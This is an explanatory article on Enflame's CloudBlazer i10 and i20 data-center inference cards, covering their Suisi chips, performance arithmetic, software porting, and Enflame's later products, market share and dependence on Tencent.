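# Enflame's CloudBlazer i10 and i20 inference cards

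## The first chip and the i10, 2018 to 2020

The CloudBlazer i10 and i20 are data center accelerator cards, circuit boards that carry an AI chip and its memory and plug into a server. Enflame, a chip company in Shanghai, designed both for inference, which means running AI models that have already been trained. It announced the i10 in 2020 and the i20 in 2021. CloudBlazer (in Chinese Yunsui, 云燧) is Enflame's brand for its first two generations of cards, and the letter in a card's name shows its purpose, T for training and i for inference. The chips are called Suisi (邃思). The i10 uses Suisi 1.0, Enflame's first chip, which the company also called the DTU 1.0 in English. The i20 uses Suisi 2.5.

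### Why a data center buys inference cards

A neural network mostly multiplies and adds. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called parameters or weights, adds up the products and passes the sums to the next layer. Training uses a large number of examples to find good weights, and inference applies the finished weights to new data. Enflame's *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2026), the draft prospectus for its share listing in Shanghai, makes the same distinction.

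Training and inference use mostly the same arithmetic but place different demands on a machine. Training runs each example forward through the network, then works backward to correct the weights. The machine must store intermediate results until the backward pass, and when many cards share the job, they must keep exchanging corrections. Inference only runs forward. A single request, such as labeling one photograph, is a small job, but requests arrive all day and a person is usually waiting for the answer.

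A training card can also run inference, but it is expensive for the job. In *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市申请文件的审核问询函之回复报告* (2026), a reply to questions from the Shanghai exchange, Enflame compares what buyers want from the two kinds of card. For training, they want as much performance as they can get at a tolerable cost. For inference, they want enough performance for the service, and after that the best value. An inference card can therefore use cheaper memory and slower links to neighboring cards, and its owner can tolerate somewhat more faults. Enflame was describing the market of 2026, when models were far larger than in 2020, so not all the technical details apply to the earlier period, though the economic reasoning does. A company that answers millions of requests a day pays for its inference hardware on every request, in purchase price and in electricity.

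One important property of a card is the set of number formats it handles. FP32 is a 32-bit format for numbers with a fractional part. FP16 and BF16 use 16 bits (BF16 keeps the wide range of FP32 but stores fewer digits), and INT8 is an 8-bit format for whole numbers. Shorter numbers take less room in memory and less time to move, and their multipliers need less circuitry, so a designer can fit more of them on a chip. Shorter numbers are also rounded more coarsely. Rounding can erase the many tiny corrections that training adds up, but a finished model usually tolerates it, so operators often convert a model to 16 or 8 bits before they put it into service. Manufacturers quote speed in TFLOPS, trillions of floating-point operations per second, or in TOPS for whole numbers. Both are theoretical peaks, which assume that every multiplier is busy on every clock cycle.

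The other property is memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that the memory can deliver to the chip. If data arrives more slowly than the chip can process it, the multipliers sit idle. Either arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth can therefore limit how fast a card runs a given layer of a network.

### The founders and their first large investor

Zhao Lidong and Zhang Yalin signed Enflame's articles of association on 1 March 2018 and completed its registration on 19 March, with a registered capital of one million yuan split equally between them. Both had worked at the American processor company AMD. According to Enflame's prospectus, Zhang stayed there until November 2017 and led the development of several chips, including the main chip of Microsoft's Xbox One. Zhao left AMD in October 2014 and spent the next three years at the Chinese chip group Tsinghua Unigroup, where he ran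 its subsidiary RDA Microelectronics. Enflame is "fabless", meaning that it designs chips and pays other firms to manufacture, package and test them.

Tencent, the internet company behind the messaging service WeChat, seems to have invested within months of Enflame's founding. Aifun.cc, a directory of AI products, reports that Tencent led a first round of 340 million yuan in August 2018. The directory is weak evidence for the exact sum and month, but the prospectus supports the broader account. Tencent and an affiliated fund held 20.26 percent of Enflame in April 2026, the largest stake of any outside investor, and the two companies began doing business in 2019 with a small trial in a single application. Tencent, which had a very large inference load of its own, was therefore a shareholder before Enflame had an inference card to offer.

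### Inside the first chip

Enflame launched its first product, the CloudBlazer T10 training card, on 12 December 2019. The same day, GlobalFoundries (2019), an American contract manufacturer, announced that it was making the card's chip, the DTU ("Deep Thinking Unit"). The DTU has more than 14 billion transistors and uses GlobalFoundries' 12LP process, a 12-nanometer technology that was already behind the leading edge. Samples already existed, and GlobalFoundries planned to start production in early 2020 at its Fab 8 plant in Malta, New York. The press release quotes an analyst, Patrick Moorhead, who took the chip as proof that data-center AI could do without the most expensive processes, but GlobalFoundries had a commercial interest in promoting that view.

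*AI Compute Chip from Enflame* (Liu and Feng, 2021), presented later at the Hot Chips conference in August 2021, gave the fullest description. It describes a chip with 32 computing cores in four clusters of eight, and the cores in each cluster share a pool of memory. Forty data-transfer engines move data, four high-speed links connect the chip to others, and a PCIe 4.0 interface connects it to the host server. Two stacks of HBM2, a generation of high-bandwidth memory, sit next to the chip in the same package and together deliver 512 gigabytes per second. The chip and memory rest on an interposer, a slice of silicon with room for far more wires than a circuit board. The slide on the package lists 3,600 connections.

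Enflame calls the core GCU-CARE 1.0. It has a scalar unit for control and bookkeeping, a vector unit that applies one operation to a row of numbers, and a tensor unit for matrix multiplication, which provides most of the speed. The core is a VLIW ("very long instruction word") processor, in which each instruction bundles several operations that run side by side. The compiler decides in advance which operations to group, which saves circuitry. Enflame classes its chips as domain-specific architectures, meaning that it designed them around AI arithmetic instead of adapting a general-purpose graphics processor.

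The tensor unit of each core contains 256 small multiply units. Each can do one 32-bit multiply-add per clock cycle (a multiplication whose result goes straight into a running sum), or four at 16 or 8 bits. Liu and Feng list the peaks that result:

| Number format | Multiply-adds per core per cycle | Peak of the whole chip |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 256 | 20 TFLOPS |
| FP16, BF16 | 1,024 | 80 TFLOPS |
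| INT32 | 256 | 20 TOPS |
| INT16, INT8 | 1,024 | 80 TOPS |

The clock speed isn't stated, but it can be calculated from the table. Counting a multiply-add as two operations, the chip performs 32 × 256 × 2 = 16,384 operations per cycle at FP32, so it must run at about 1.2 GHz to reach 20 trillion per second. At FP16, it performs 32 × 1,024 × 2 = 65,536 operations per cycle, and reaching 80 trillion per second also requires about 1.2 GHz.

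The last row is unusual for inference. Going from 32 to 16 bits makes the chip four times as fast, but going from 16 to 8 bits gains nothing. Designers of inference chips commonly make the 8-bit rate twice the 16-bit rate, because 8-bit models are such a large part of the work. A multiply unit in the DTU 1.0 does four small multiplications per cycle whether the numbers have 16 bits or 8. That is a reasonable choice for a training chip, because 8-bit whole numbers were of little use in training.

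### One layer on its way through

Suppose a layer connects each of its 1,024 inputs to each of its 1,024 outputs, with all numbers in FP16. It has a little over a million weights, which take up about 2.1 megabytes. Suppose also that the server runs 16 requests together as a batch.

The weights start out in the HBM2 memory. A data-transfer engine copies a block of them, along with a block of the inputs, across the chip's internal network to memory close to a core. Liu and Feng list slicing, padding, reshaping, joining, mirroring and several other operations that the engines can perform on the data during the transfer, so that the cores needn't use cycles on them. Copying and computing run independently, so an engine can fetch the next block while a core works on the current one. The software must synchronize the two.

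The tensor unit then multiplies a block of 16 requests by 4 inputs with a block of 4 inputs by 16 outputs, one of the matrix shapes the hardware supports directly. The result has 16 × 16 = 256 entries, one for each multiply unit, and each entry needs four multiplications, the number a unit can do in one cycle at 16 bits. Each of the two blocks holds 64 numbers of 16 bits, or 1,024 bits, which is the width of the core's data bus. The other supported shapes are longer and thinner (64 × 4 times 4 × 4, for instance) but also take 1,024 multiply-adds, so the software can pick whichever wastes the least capacity on a given layer.

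One such step covers only 4 of the 1,024 inputs, so the core repeats it 256 times. The running sums stay in registers beside the multiply units, in FP32 if needed to keep rounding errors from accumulating. The core then applies the simple function that follows the multiplication, such as replacing negative values with zero. General vector operations like this use only 32 of the 256 units. Finally, a transfer engine moves the results out as inputs for the next layer.

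The 1,024 outputs make 64 blocks of 16, or two for each of the 32 cores. Each block takes 256 steps, so two take 512 cycles, about 0.4 microseconds at 1.2 GHz. Reading 2.1 megabytes of weights at 512 gigabytes per second takes about 4.1 microseconds, so the multipliers would be idle for roughly nine tenths of the time.

Dividing the chip's 80 trillion operations per second by its memory bandwidth of 512 billion bytes per second gives about 156 operations per byte. A layer that does less arithmetic than that for each byte it reads from memory is limited by the bandwidth, and the 80 TFLOPS become the limit only above that figure. In the example, each two-byte weight is used in one multiply-add per request, so a batch of 16 gives 16 operations per byte, about a tenth of what the chip could use. The operator would have to collect more than 150 requests to keep the multipliers busy, and the first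 user in the batch would have to wait for the last request to arrive. Keeping the weights on the chip between batches would also help, if they fit, but the slides give no sizes for the on-chip memories.

Convolutions, the layers that dominate image recognition, are better suited to such a chip because they apply the same small set of weights at every position in a picture. A typical convolution from the middle of an image network has 3 × 3 filters, 256 channels in and out, and a grid of 14 × 14 positions. For a single image, it performs about 231 million operations and moves about 1.4 megabytes of weights, inputs and outputs. That is about 167 operations per byte, just above the threshold even without batching. Liu and Feng note that the tensor unit accelerates convolution, and the two halves of the design fit that kind of work rather well.

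By the same calculation, converting a model to 8-bit numbers (INT8) could speed up only the layers limited by bandwidth, because INT8 halves the bytes moved but doesn't raise the chip's peak arithmetic rate. The first layer would run almost twice as fast, while the convolution, which is already limited by arithmetic, would take the same time.

The chip can also save power by skipping calculations that involve zeros, which are often common in neural networks. Liu and Feng show that when half of the values are zero, power falls to between 61 and 66 percent of its normal level, depending on whether one counts only the arithmetic units or the whole core. They report no gain in speed.

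### The i10

The i10 appeared in December 2020, a year after the T10, according to aifun.cc. The site's December date for the T10's launch matches the manufacturer's release, but it is the only one of the site's dates that can be checked against a better source.

A product table in Enflame's reply to the exchange lists both the T1X training series and the i1X inference series under Suisi 1.0. The i10 and T10 therefore share a chip design, so any differences between them must be in the board, settings or software.

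The training side is well documented. The T10 is a PCIe card, which fits an ordinary server slot, and draws 225 watts. The T11 puts the same chip on an OAM module, an open standard for accelerators that sit flat on a shared baseboard, and draws 300 watts. Much of the engineering went into making many cards work together, which an inference service doesn't need if its model fits on one card. The links between cards carry 200 gigabytes per second per card, and Liu and Feng describe servers with eight cards and racks with 64. In their largest test, 160 cards together reached about 82 percent of 160 times the speed of a single card, though they don't name the model they trained.

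The i10's peak rates, memory capacity, power draw and form factor remain unconfirmed. Enflame may well have published them at the launch, but the Hot Chips slides omit the i10, and the table in the reply to the exchange names the series without specifications. The memory capacity of the chip, which limits the models a card can run, is also unconfirmed. ServeTheHome's *Enflame DTU 1.0 AI Compute Chip at Hot Chips 33*, written live during the talk, reports that the audience did not learn how much HBM2 the package holds.

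If the i10 carries a complete Suisi 1.0 with both memory stacks, and runs it no faster than the training cards do, it cannot exceed 20 TFLOPS at FP32, 80 TFLOPS at FP16, 80 TOPS at INT8 and 512 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The real figures could be lower, because makers of inference cards often reduce the clock speed to save power, and a cheaper card might also use chips in which a few cores don't work.

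The i10 used a training chip for inference. Its buyer got strong 16-bit arithmetic and fast memory, but also paid for four chip-to-chip links and a full set of 32-bit formats that inference rarely needs. Its peak 8-bit throughput, which an inference customer would look at first, was no higher than its 16-bit peak. Enflame, then less than three years old, still had good reason to reuse the chip, since a separate one for inference would have required another design, another round of manufacturing and more software to tune. It built separate chips in the next generation, with Suisi 2.0 for training and Suisi 2.5 for inference.

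## The i20 and its new chip, 2021

Enflame released two chips in 2021. Suisi 2.0, for training, was released in July and used in the CloudBlazer T20 and T21. Suisi 2.5, for inference, was released in December with the i20. In its reply to the exchange, Enflame dates the main development of its second-generation technology from January 2020 to April 2021, so work on the i10's successor was under way almost a year before the i10 was released.

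### Why the generation had two chips

The reason was largely commercial. Enflame says its plan is to explore the training market step by step while releasing inference products quickly, because they reach paying customers sooner and the income can support its training work. Suisi 2.0 was a small-scale attempt at the training market, while Suisi 2.5 was meant to sell in volume to customers who cared about the value they got from a single card or server.

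The inference chip, Suisi 2.5, has four fifths of Suisi 2.0's peak FP32 throughput and less than half of its memory bandwidth. *燧原科技“邃思2.0”再获“中国芯•年度重大创新突破产品”殊荣* (2021), published by the Chinese news site Huanqiu (环球网) in the month of the i20's launch, gives Suisi 2.0 a peak of 40 TFLOPS at FP32 and 160 TFLOPS at TF32, a format that uses fewer digits than FP32 to speed up matrix multiplication. It also reports links of 300 gigabytes per second between cards and 3.5 times the memory bandwidth of the first chip, or about 1.8 terabytes per second. Suisi 2.5 reaches 32 TFLOPS at FP32 and has a memory bandwidth of 819 gigabytes per second.

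In its prospectus, Enflame lists the T2x training cards at 300 watts and the i2x inference cards at 150. An Enflame rack of 32 T20 cards has two 200-gigabit network links between computing nodes, while a rack of 64 i20 cards has two 25-gigabit links. Each rack has one terabyte of card memory, so a T20 has 32 gigabytes and an i20 has 16.

Developing a second chip added another risk of failure, but Enflame says all five of its chips so far, including these two, worked on their first manufacturing run.

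### From 32 cores to 24

The second generation has 24 cores, down from 32 in the first, and Enflame says it has twice the computing power. These figures describe the generation as a whole, so an i20 may not run all 24 cores. If it does, each core delivers about 1.33 TFLOPS at FP32, slightly more than twice the 0.625 TFLOPS of a DTU 1.0 core. A core could reach that rate with 512 multiply-adds per cycle, double the old number, at a clock speed of 1.3 GHz. Fewer, larger cores use less of the chip for control circuits, but they are harder to keep fully busy when a layer is small.

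The bigger change for inference was in 8-bit arithmetic. According to 环球网, Suisi 2.5 has a peak INT8 rate of 256 TOPS, and its floating-point and integer rates are 1.8 and 3.6 times those of Enflame's first inference product. The integer gain is twice as large because INT8 runs eight times as fast as FP32 on the new chip, compared with four times on the first.

Those ratios also provide performance figures missing from the record of the i10. Dividing the i20's 32 TFLOPS by 1.8 and its 256 TOPS by 3.6 gives the i10 about 18 TFLOPS at FP32 and 71 TOPS at INT8. Both are roughly a tenth below the 20 and 80 that Liu and Feng list for the full chip, as one would expect from a Suisi 1.0 running at a lower clock speed on a 150-watt board instead of the T10's 225-watt one.

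Suisi 2.5 moved to HBM2E memory, a faster version of HBM2. Its bandwidth of 819 gigabytes per second matches that of two stacks, each with 1,024 data lines running at 3.2 gigabits per second, so the chip probably kept its predecessor's two-stack layout.

Enflame calls the second-generation architecture GCU-CARA 2.0 and describes it as suited to inference and small-scale training for "traditional" AI models. The term covers the image and language networks in use before large language models became dominant. The prospectus labels the version in Suisi 2.5 as generation 2.5 but does not explain what the ".5" means.

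| | i10 | i20 |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | December 2020 | December 2021 |
| Chip | Suisi 1.0 | Suisi 2.5 |
| FP32 peak | About 18 TFLOPS (derived) | 32 TFLOPS |
| FP16 and BF16 peak | About 71 TFLOPS (derived) | Unconfirmed; 128 TFLOPS if half the INT8 rate |
| INT8 peak | About 71 TOPS (derived) | 256 TOPS |
| Memory | HBM2, probably 8 or 16 GB | HBM2E, 16 GB (derived from the rack total) |
| Memory bandwidth | Up to 512 GB/s | 819 GB/s |
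| Board power | 150 W | 150 W |
| Process | 12 nm, GlobalFoundries | 12 nm, reportedly GlobalFoundries |

The i10's memory capacity is the least certain figure. 环球网 says Suisi 2.0 has four times the capacity of the first chip. The first generation would therefore have 8 gigabytes if the comparison is with the T20's 32 gigabytes, or 16 if it is with the 64 gigabytes that aifun.cc gives for Enflame's second training generation.

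The i20's speedup over the i10 depends on the layer. The convolution worked through for the first chip does about 335 operations per byte in INT8. The i20 needs 313 to keep its multipliers busy (256 trillion operations per second divided by 819 billion bytes per second), so arithmetic is the limit and the layer could run the full 3.6 times as fast as on an i10. Memory bandwidth limits the small-batch fully connected layer on both cards, so its speedup is only the ratio of the bandwidths, 1.6, or somewhat more if the i10 runs its memory below the full rate.

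### Two conflicts in the record

aifun.cc gives the i20 an INT8 rate of 400 TOPS. That is almost certainly wrong. Combined with the 3.6-fold gain announced at launch, it would put the i10 at 111 TOPS, well above the 80 that its chip can reach. The directory also credits the T20 and T21 with 150 TFLOPS at FP32 and 600 at TF32, each 3.75 times the announced peak of Suisi 2.0. The 256 TOPS figure dates from the launch and agrees with what Enflame engineers had presented about the earlier chip.

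The chip's foundry is less certain. A launch report in the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES, *China-based Enflame releases new-generation AI inference acceleration card*, cites Zhang Yalin and states that GlobalFoundries makes Suisi 2.5 on its 12-nanometer process. In *Enflame/Suiyuan AI processor chip*, the graphics industry analyst Jon Peddie writes that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Suisi 2.0 on its own 12-nanometer process.

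The two reports concern different chips, so both could be right. But a design has to be redrawn for each foundry's process, and a young company would need a strong reason to do that twice in one year for two chips with the same generation of cores. For the i20, the better evidence points to GlobalFoundries, which had made the first chip and which DIGITIMES named at the time. Peddie's summary is undated and imprecise elsewhere, giving a 2023 launch for a "Suisi 3.0" where Enflame's prospectus lists a Suisi 320 in 2024. The maker of Suisi 2.0 remains uncertain. Both sources agree on 12 nanometers.

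### Did a 12 nm chip match 7 nm GPUs?

At the launch, Enflame claimed that Suisi 2.5 had computing power comparable to that of 7-nanometer GPUs. The claim mattered because a smaller process fits more transistors into the same area and uses less energy each time one switches, and competitors were already moving to 7 nanometers. DIGITIMES reports that Baidu started producing its second Kunlun chip on that process in August 2021.

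The claim fails against Nvidia's A100, the best-known 7 nm GPU. Enflame itself lists the 80-gigabyte A100 at 312 TFLOPS in FP16, with 2.0 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and a power rating of 400 watts. The i20 has about two fifths of that bandwidth and a fifth of the memory. If the 128 TFLOPS in the table is right, its FP16 rate is also about two fifths of the A100's. The i20 uses three eighths of the power, so the two are close in performance per watt.

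The A100 was mainly for training, though, so Nvidia's 2021 inference cards are a fairer comparison. Nvidia rated the A30, a 7 nm card that drew 165 watts, at 330 TOPS in INT8 and 933 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The i20's INT8 rating is 22 percent lower and its bandwidth 12 percent lower. Nvidia rated the A10, an 8 nm card that drew 150 watts like the i20, at 250 TOPS and 600 gigabytes per second. The i20's INT8 rating is slightly higher than the A10's, and its bandwidth is much higher. Both Nvidia cards had 24 gigabytes of memory, compared with 16 on the i20.

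The comparison with a later card, Intel's Flex 170, is similar. Intel (2023) lists it at 150 watts, 16 TFLOPS in FP32, 250 TOPS in INT8 and 16 gigabytes of memory, which is close to the i20 except that the FP32 rate is half as high. According to TechPowerUp's *Intel Data-Center GPU Flex Series "Arctic Sound-M" Launched* (2022), the Flex chips use a 6 nm process. But the Flex 170 also has circuits for ray tracing and video that the i20 lacks, because Intel sold it for cloud gaming and virtual desktops too.

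That probably explains most of it. Enflame argues that a chip designed only for AI can do more useful arithmetic in the same area than one that must also handle graphics or scientific computing. A designer on an older process can also build a larger chip and run it more slowly, which uses more silicon but less power.

Process size is a poor guide to peak efficiency. Nvidia's T4, a 12 nm inference card from 2018, was rated for 130 TOPS at 70 watts, slightly more per watt than the i20 offered three years later.

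The claim is fair for mid-sized inference cards if "computing power" means the peak rate on the data sheet. That rate doesn't measure speed on real models. The proper test of that would be an independent benchmark that runs the same network at the same accuracy on each card.

### An image classifier on the i20

ResNet-50, an image classifier with 50 layers, is a common yardstick for inference hardware. It needs about 8 billion operations for one picture of 224 by 224 pixels. At INT8, the i20's ceiling is therefore

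256 trillion operations per second ÷ 8 billion operations per image = 32,000 images per second.

The same division gives the i10 about 8,900 images per second, and the i20 running in FP32 only 4,000.

Memory bandwidth sets a second limit. ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million weights, and its convolutions produce about 11 million intermediate values per image. In INT8, each takes one byte. If every layer writes its results to memory and the next layer reads them back, each image generates about 22 megabytes of traffic, so 819 gigabytes per second would support about 37,000 images per second. This assumes a batch large enough that reading the weights adds little traffic per image. With one image at a time, the weights add 25.6 megabytes per image, and the limit drops to about 17,000 images per second. Software can raise both limits by keeping intermediate results on the chip.

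Real throughput is lower than either figure. The matrix units work on blocks of fixed shapes, and many layers don't divide evenly into them. The first layer of ResNet-50 has only three input channels (red, green and blue), and the last convolutions work on a grid of 7 by 7 positions, which is hard to divide evenly among 24 cores. Pooling and the additions that join separate branches of the network make little or no use of the matrix units, so most of the 256 TOPS is idle while they run. The card may also have to lower its clock speed under sustained load to stay within 150 watts.

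The rest of the server can also limit throughput. Sending 32,000 uncompressed pictures a second to the card takes about 4.8 gigabytes per second, which a modern server slot can handle, but decoding and resizing that many compressed photographs would occupy many processor cores. An online service also rarely has a full batch waiting. If the card averaged 40 percent of its arithmetic peak, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would classify 12,800 images per second.

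### Moving a model from Nvidia hardware

Most models that an i20 might run were first developed on Nvidia GPUs, in a framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow. The framework describes a network as a graph of operators, such as convolution, matrix multiplication and addition. To run these operators on Nvidia GPUs, it calls code written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which doesn't run on Enflame's chips. Moving a model to the i20 therefore requires new implementations of the operators, though the trained weights, which are only numbers, can be reused unchanged.

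Enflame describes its TopsRider software platform as having five layers: firmware, drivers, a development kit with the programming language and compiler, libraries of operators and communication routines, and support for the frameworks on top. An engineer moving a model to Enflame's hardware loads it through a framework, and the software matches each operator in the model's graph to a version in Enflame's library. The compiler then examines the whole graph and can merge neighboring operators, such as a convolution and the function that follows it, so that the intermediate result doesn't have to be written to memory and read back.

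If the library lacks an operator, an engineer has to write it. For INT8, the engineer must also choose the scale each layer uses to round its numbers, usually by running sample data through the model, and then check that the model's answers are still accurate enough. Tuning for speed comes last and can take the longest.

The second-generation software mainly changed how operators are created. According to Enflame, the first version relied on the compiler to optimize data flow across the whole network, aiming for the most speed the hardware could give. The second gave up some of that specialization for ease of use. Programmers could write operators through a C++-based interface, and a just-in-time compiler, which generates code when the program needs it, turned them into efficient routines. The software still compiled the whole graph as a further step.

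In a passage about the training chip, 环球网 lists similar changes in TopsRider 2.0: operators that cover a wider range of cases, an open interface for adding custom operators, and better handling of dynamic models. In a dynamic model, the sizes of the data or the path through the network can change from one request to the next. Such models are hard to run on a chip whose compiler is designed to plan everything in advance.

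According to the same report, the vast majority of models could move to TopsRider 2.0 seamlessly. That claim was launch publicity. Enflame was more cautious in 2026, when it told the exchange that every model trained on Nvidia's platform needs some adaptation before it runs on another company's, and that internet services need further tuning on any chip. Without that tuning, it warned, the services could run inefficiently, with long delays and unstable operation.

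Enflame also says that one person can now port a CUDA application of medium difficulty in one day. That figure doesn't apply to 2021. Enflame attributes the short time partly to years of work on its library and partly to the market settling on about ten large models with the same basic structure. A company buying i20s in 2021 would have had image, speech and recommendation models of many designs, each with its own operators.

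Some of Enflame's Chinese competitors instead made their chips compatible with CUDA, so that existing programs need few changes. Enflame objects that Nvidia can break this compatibility with any new version, and that a faithful copy inherits CUDA's bugs. Both points are reasonable, but Enflame's independence from CUDA meant that its early customers had to rely on a young library and on Enflame's engineers to extend it. The software did not support PyTorch's native operators, for instance, until its third generation.

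## Large language models and the cards that replaced the i20, 2023 to 2026

At the end of 2023, Enflame wrote down its unsold second-generation products (the T20, T21 and i20) by 125.8 million yuan because it had no orders for them. Enflame does not break this figure down by card. Its revenue for the year was 301 million yuan. After the write-down, Enflame's inventory was on the books at 39 percent of its original value.

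### Two reasons for the write-down

Enflame gave the exchange two reasons. The first was that ChatGPT had become hugely popular in 2023 and demand had moved from traditional models to large ones based on the Transformer, a network design that relates each word in a text to the others. The second generation had too little computing power for its size, too little memory and poor support for newer algorithms, so Enflame expected only small orders from customers who still ran traditional models. The other reason was that Enflame planned to start mass production of its third generation in 2024 and shift its sales to those products.

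The change in demand seems to have mattered more than the planned successor. Enflame had started developing the third generation in July 2021, five months before it released the i20, and had nearly finished by December 2022, yet it made no large write-down at the end of that year. The planned successor alone had not made the stock unsalable, though it was also a year further from production then.

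Enflame says its second-generation chips can run large models, but not fast enough for real services. Better software could not have solved this, because software can only bring a chip closer to its theoretical peak, and the chip's design determines that peak.

### A language model on the i20

A large language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and answers in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once. The chip uses each weight it reads for many tokens, so arithmetic speed limits this stage. In the second, called decoding, the model writes the answer one token at a time. The chip has to read nearly all the weights again for each new token, so memory bandwidth is the limit.

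The i20 had enough arithmetic for prefill on a small model. A prompt of 1,000 tokens takes about 14 trillion operations on a model with 7 billion parameters, or about a tenth of a second at the card's probable FP16 peak of 128 TFLOPS. Decoding is harder. At 16 bits, the model's weights take up

7 billion parameters × 2 bytes = 14 gigabytes,

which just fits into the i20's 16 gigabytes. With a bandwidth of 819 gigabytes per second, the card can read them about 58 times a second, so a single user gets at most 58 tokens a second.

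That is faster than most people read, but the card would be using less than one percent of its arithmetic capacity. To make the service affordable, the operator has to batch many users' requests, and the i20 lacks the memory for this. The card must store intermediate results for every token of every conversation or recompute them at each step. In a typical 7-billion-parameter model of 2023, with 32 layers each 4,096 numbers wide, these results take about half a megabyte per token. The 2 gigabytes left beside the weights hold roughly 3,800 tokens, enough for four conversations of 950 tokens each. Together the four users could get about 205 tokens a second. Using the card's full arithmetic capacity would take about 156 conversations, each with room for only 24 tokens.

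Storing the weights in 8 bits would have reduced them to 7 gigabytes, doubled the limit for one user to 117 tokens a second, and left room for about 17,000 tokens of conversation. An i20 could then have been a passable server for small language models.

Larger models were impractical. The weights alone of a model with 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits, which requires nine i20s, and Enflame's servers usually hold eight cards. If each card stores some of the layers, the cards work one at a time and one user gets about 6 tokens a second. Storing a slice of every layer on each card lets them all work at once and raises the ceiling to about 53. But the cards must then exchange partial results about twice per layer, or about 160 times per token in a model with 80 layers, and some exchanges have to leave the server. Enflame says its second-generation links could coordinate 4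 to 16 cards for language models, but doesn't specify which cards had them.

The i20 fell short of Nvidia's H20, a card made for the Chinese market, mainly in memory and bandwidth. Enflame lists the H20 at 148 TFLOPS in FP16, with 96 gigabytes of memory and 4.0 terabytes per second of bandwidth. That is probably only about 16 percent more arithmetic throughput than the i20 had, but six times the memory and nearly five times the bandwidth. One H20 could generate up to 286 tokens a second for a single user with the smaller model, and two could hold the larger one. The H20 draws 400 watts to the i20's 150, so the gap is narrower per watt, though the H20 still has nearly twice the bandwidth.

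### The S60

The i20's direct successor is the S60, an inference card that entered mass production in June 2024. Its chip, the Suisi 320, consists of two chiplets, which are separate pieces of silicon joined by a fast connection in one package. Smaller pieces are easier to manufacture without defects, so this design makes a large processor cheaper to build. The card has 24 updated cores and connects to its server through PCIe 5.0, which is twice as fast as the PCIe 4.0 used in the first generation.

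Enflame replaced HBM with GDDR6, the kind of memory used on graphics cards. GDDR6 chips sit on the circuit board around the processor. They cost less than HBM stacks, but each chip delivers far less bandwidth than a stack.

Enflame was not designing for language models alone, which helps explain this odd choice for a card that followed the i20. It also aimed the S60 at recommendation, advertising and search models, and wanted the best value from a single card or server. It argues that language models with about ten billion parameters or fewer need only moderate memory capacity and bandwidth, which cheaper memory can supply. Timing probably also played a part. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, when the third generation was almost finished, so Enflame could not have planned the chip around the demand that followed.

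The same token calculation cannot be done for the S60 because its memory capacity and bandwidth remain unconfirmed. Enflame gives full specifications for Nvidia and AMD cards in a table, but describes the S60 there only as leading among Chinese inference cards. The S60 sold in large numbers, and by the end of 2024 Enflame had built an inference cluster of 10,000 third-generation cards in Qingyang, in the northwestern province of Gansu.

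### The L600

The fourth-generation L600, which uses the Suisi 400 chip, handles both training and inference. By April 2026, Enflame had shipped some units and was about to start mass production. The L600 addresses two of the problems in the i20 calculation.

The L600 supports FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. Weights stored in FP8 take up the same amount of memory as weights stored in INT8, but FP8 better handles layers that contain both very large and very small values, which are common in language models.

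The other is the exchange of results between cards. Switches can connect up to 128 L600s in one high-bandwidth group. Enflame sells the cards in cabinets of 32 or 64, which it calls supernodes. By April 2026 it had sent a 64-card system to an important customer for testing.

The L600 also depends less on the compiler than the first chip did, because it can run several threads on a core and schedule them at run time, as GPUs do. Enflame says the two kinds of chip are converging, since Nvidia has been adding specialized AI units to its GPUs. Enflame has worked with customers to train several Qwen models and small and medium-sized versions of Hunyuan, Tencent's language model, on fourth-generation hardware. It concedes that foreign chips still dominate the training of models with a trillion parameters.

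### A small share of a large market

Enflame sold 66,000 cards and modules in 2025, according to its reply to the exchange. Yicai Global's *Enflame's Stock Almost Triples in Value as Tencent-Backed Chipmaker Debuts in Shanghai* (2026) cites the prospectus for a figure of 64,900 and reports that this was nearly three times the 2024 number. Buyers in China took about 4 million accelerator cards in 2025, so Enflame had about 1.7 percent of the market, compared with about 55 percent for Nvidia.

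Enflame's share by value was much smaller, at roughly 0.2 percent. Cards and modules brought in almost 87 percent of its revenue of 990 million yuan, or about 13,000 yuan each. The whole market was worth 378 billion yuan, or about 95,000 yuan per card. The comparison is rough because the market's unit and value figures come from different research firms, but a sevenfold difference in price is too large to be an artifact of using different sources. Enflame was selling inexpensive inference cards in a market where much of the money went to training hardware.

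### Dependence on Tencent

Tencent accounted for 37.8 percent of Enflame's revenue in 2024. For 2025, China Money Network's *Enflame Technology Skyrockets 200% in Shanghai IPO* (2026) puts the share at 83.8 percent. Revenue from Tencent rose from about 273 million to 830 million yuan, while revenue from all other customers fell from about 450 million to 160 million. Most of these other customers were not internet companies. Enflame says such buyers order by project and return less often, which may explain the drop.

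Enflame depends on Tencent much more than Tencent depends on Enflame. The research firm Bernstein expects Tencent to spend about 11 billion dollars on AI infrastructure in 2026, and Tencent's payments to Enflame in 2025 equal about one percent of that. Tencent's orders set no minimum quantity for future purchases. In *China GPU race, Part 1*, Li (August 2026) wrote that Enflame's coming share listing would bring closer scrutiny of its reliance on Tencent and its persistent losses.

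Enflame replied to the exchange that it expected to gain other large customers. An internet company it calls customer A had finished testing the hardware and its own models on it, placed a small order and begun trying out a cluster on part of its live traffic. Customer B was negotiating the terms of a volume order, and several others had moved on from hardware tests to testing models. Outside the internet industry, a large telecom operator had signed a framework contract and another large company had begun to receive products. Enflame added that its agreements with Tencent don't restrict sales to anyone else. It expects Tencent's share to rise in the short term and fall in the long term.

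It also pointed to Cambricon, a Chinese competitor that earned about 80 percent of its 2024 revenue from a single customer. This shows that such concentration is common among Chinese AI chip companies, but doesn't make it safer. The tests are better evidence, because Tencent also began with a small trial. But a test doesn't guarantee a volume order, and few customers are large enough to place one. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent dominate demand from China's internet industry, and some internet companies design their own chips.

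### The listing and the months after it

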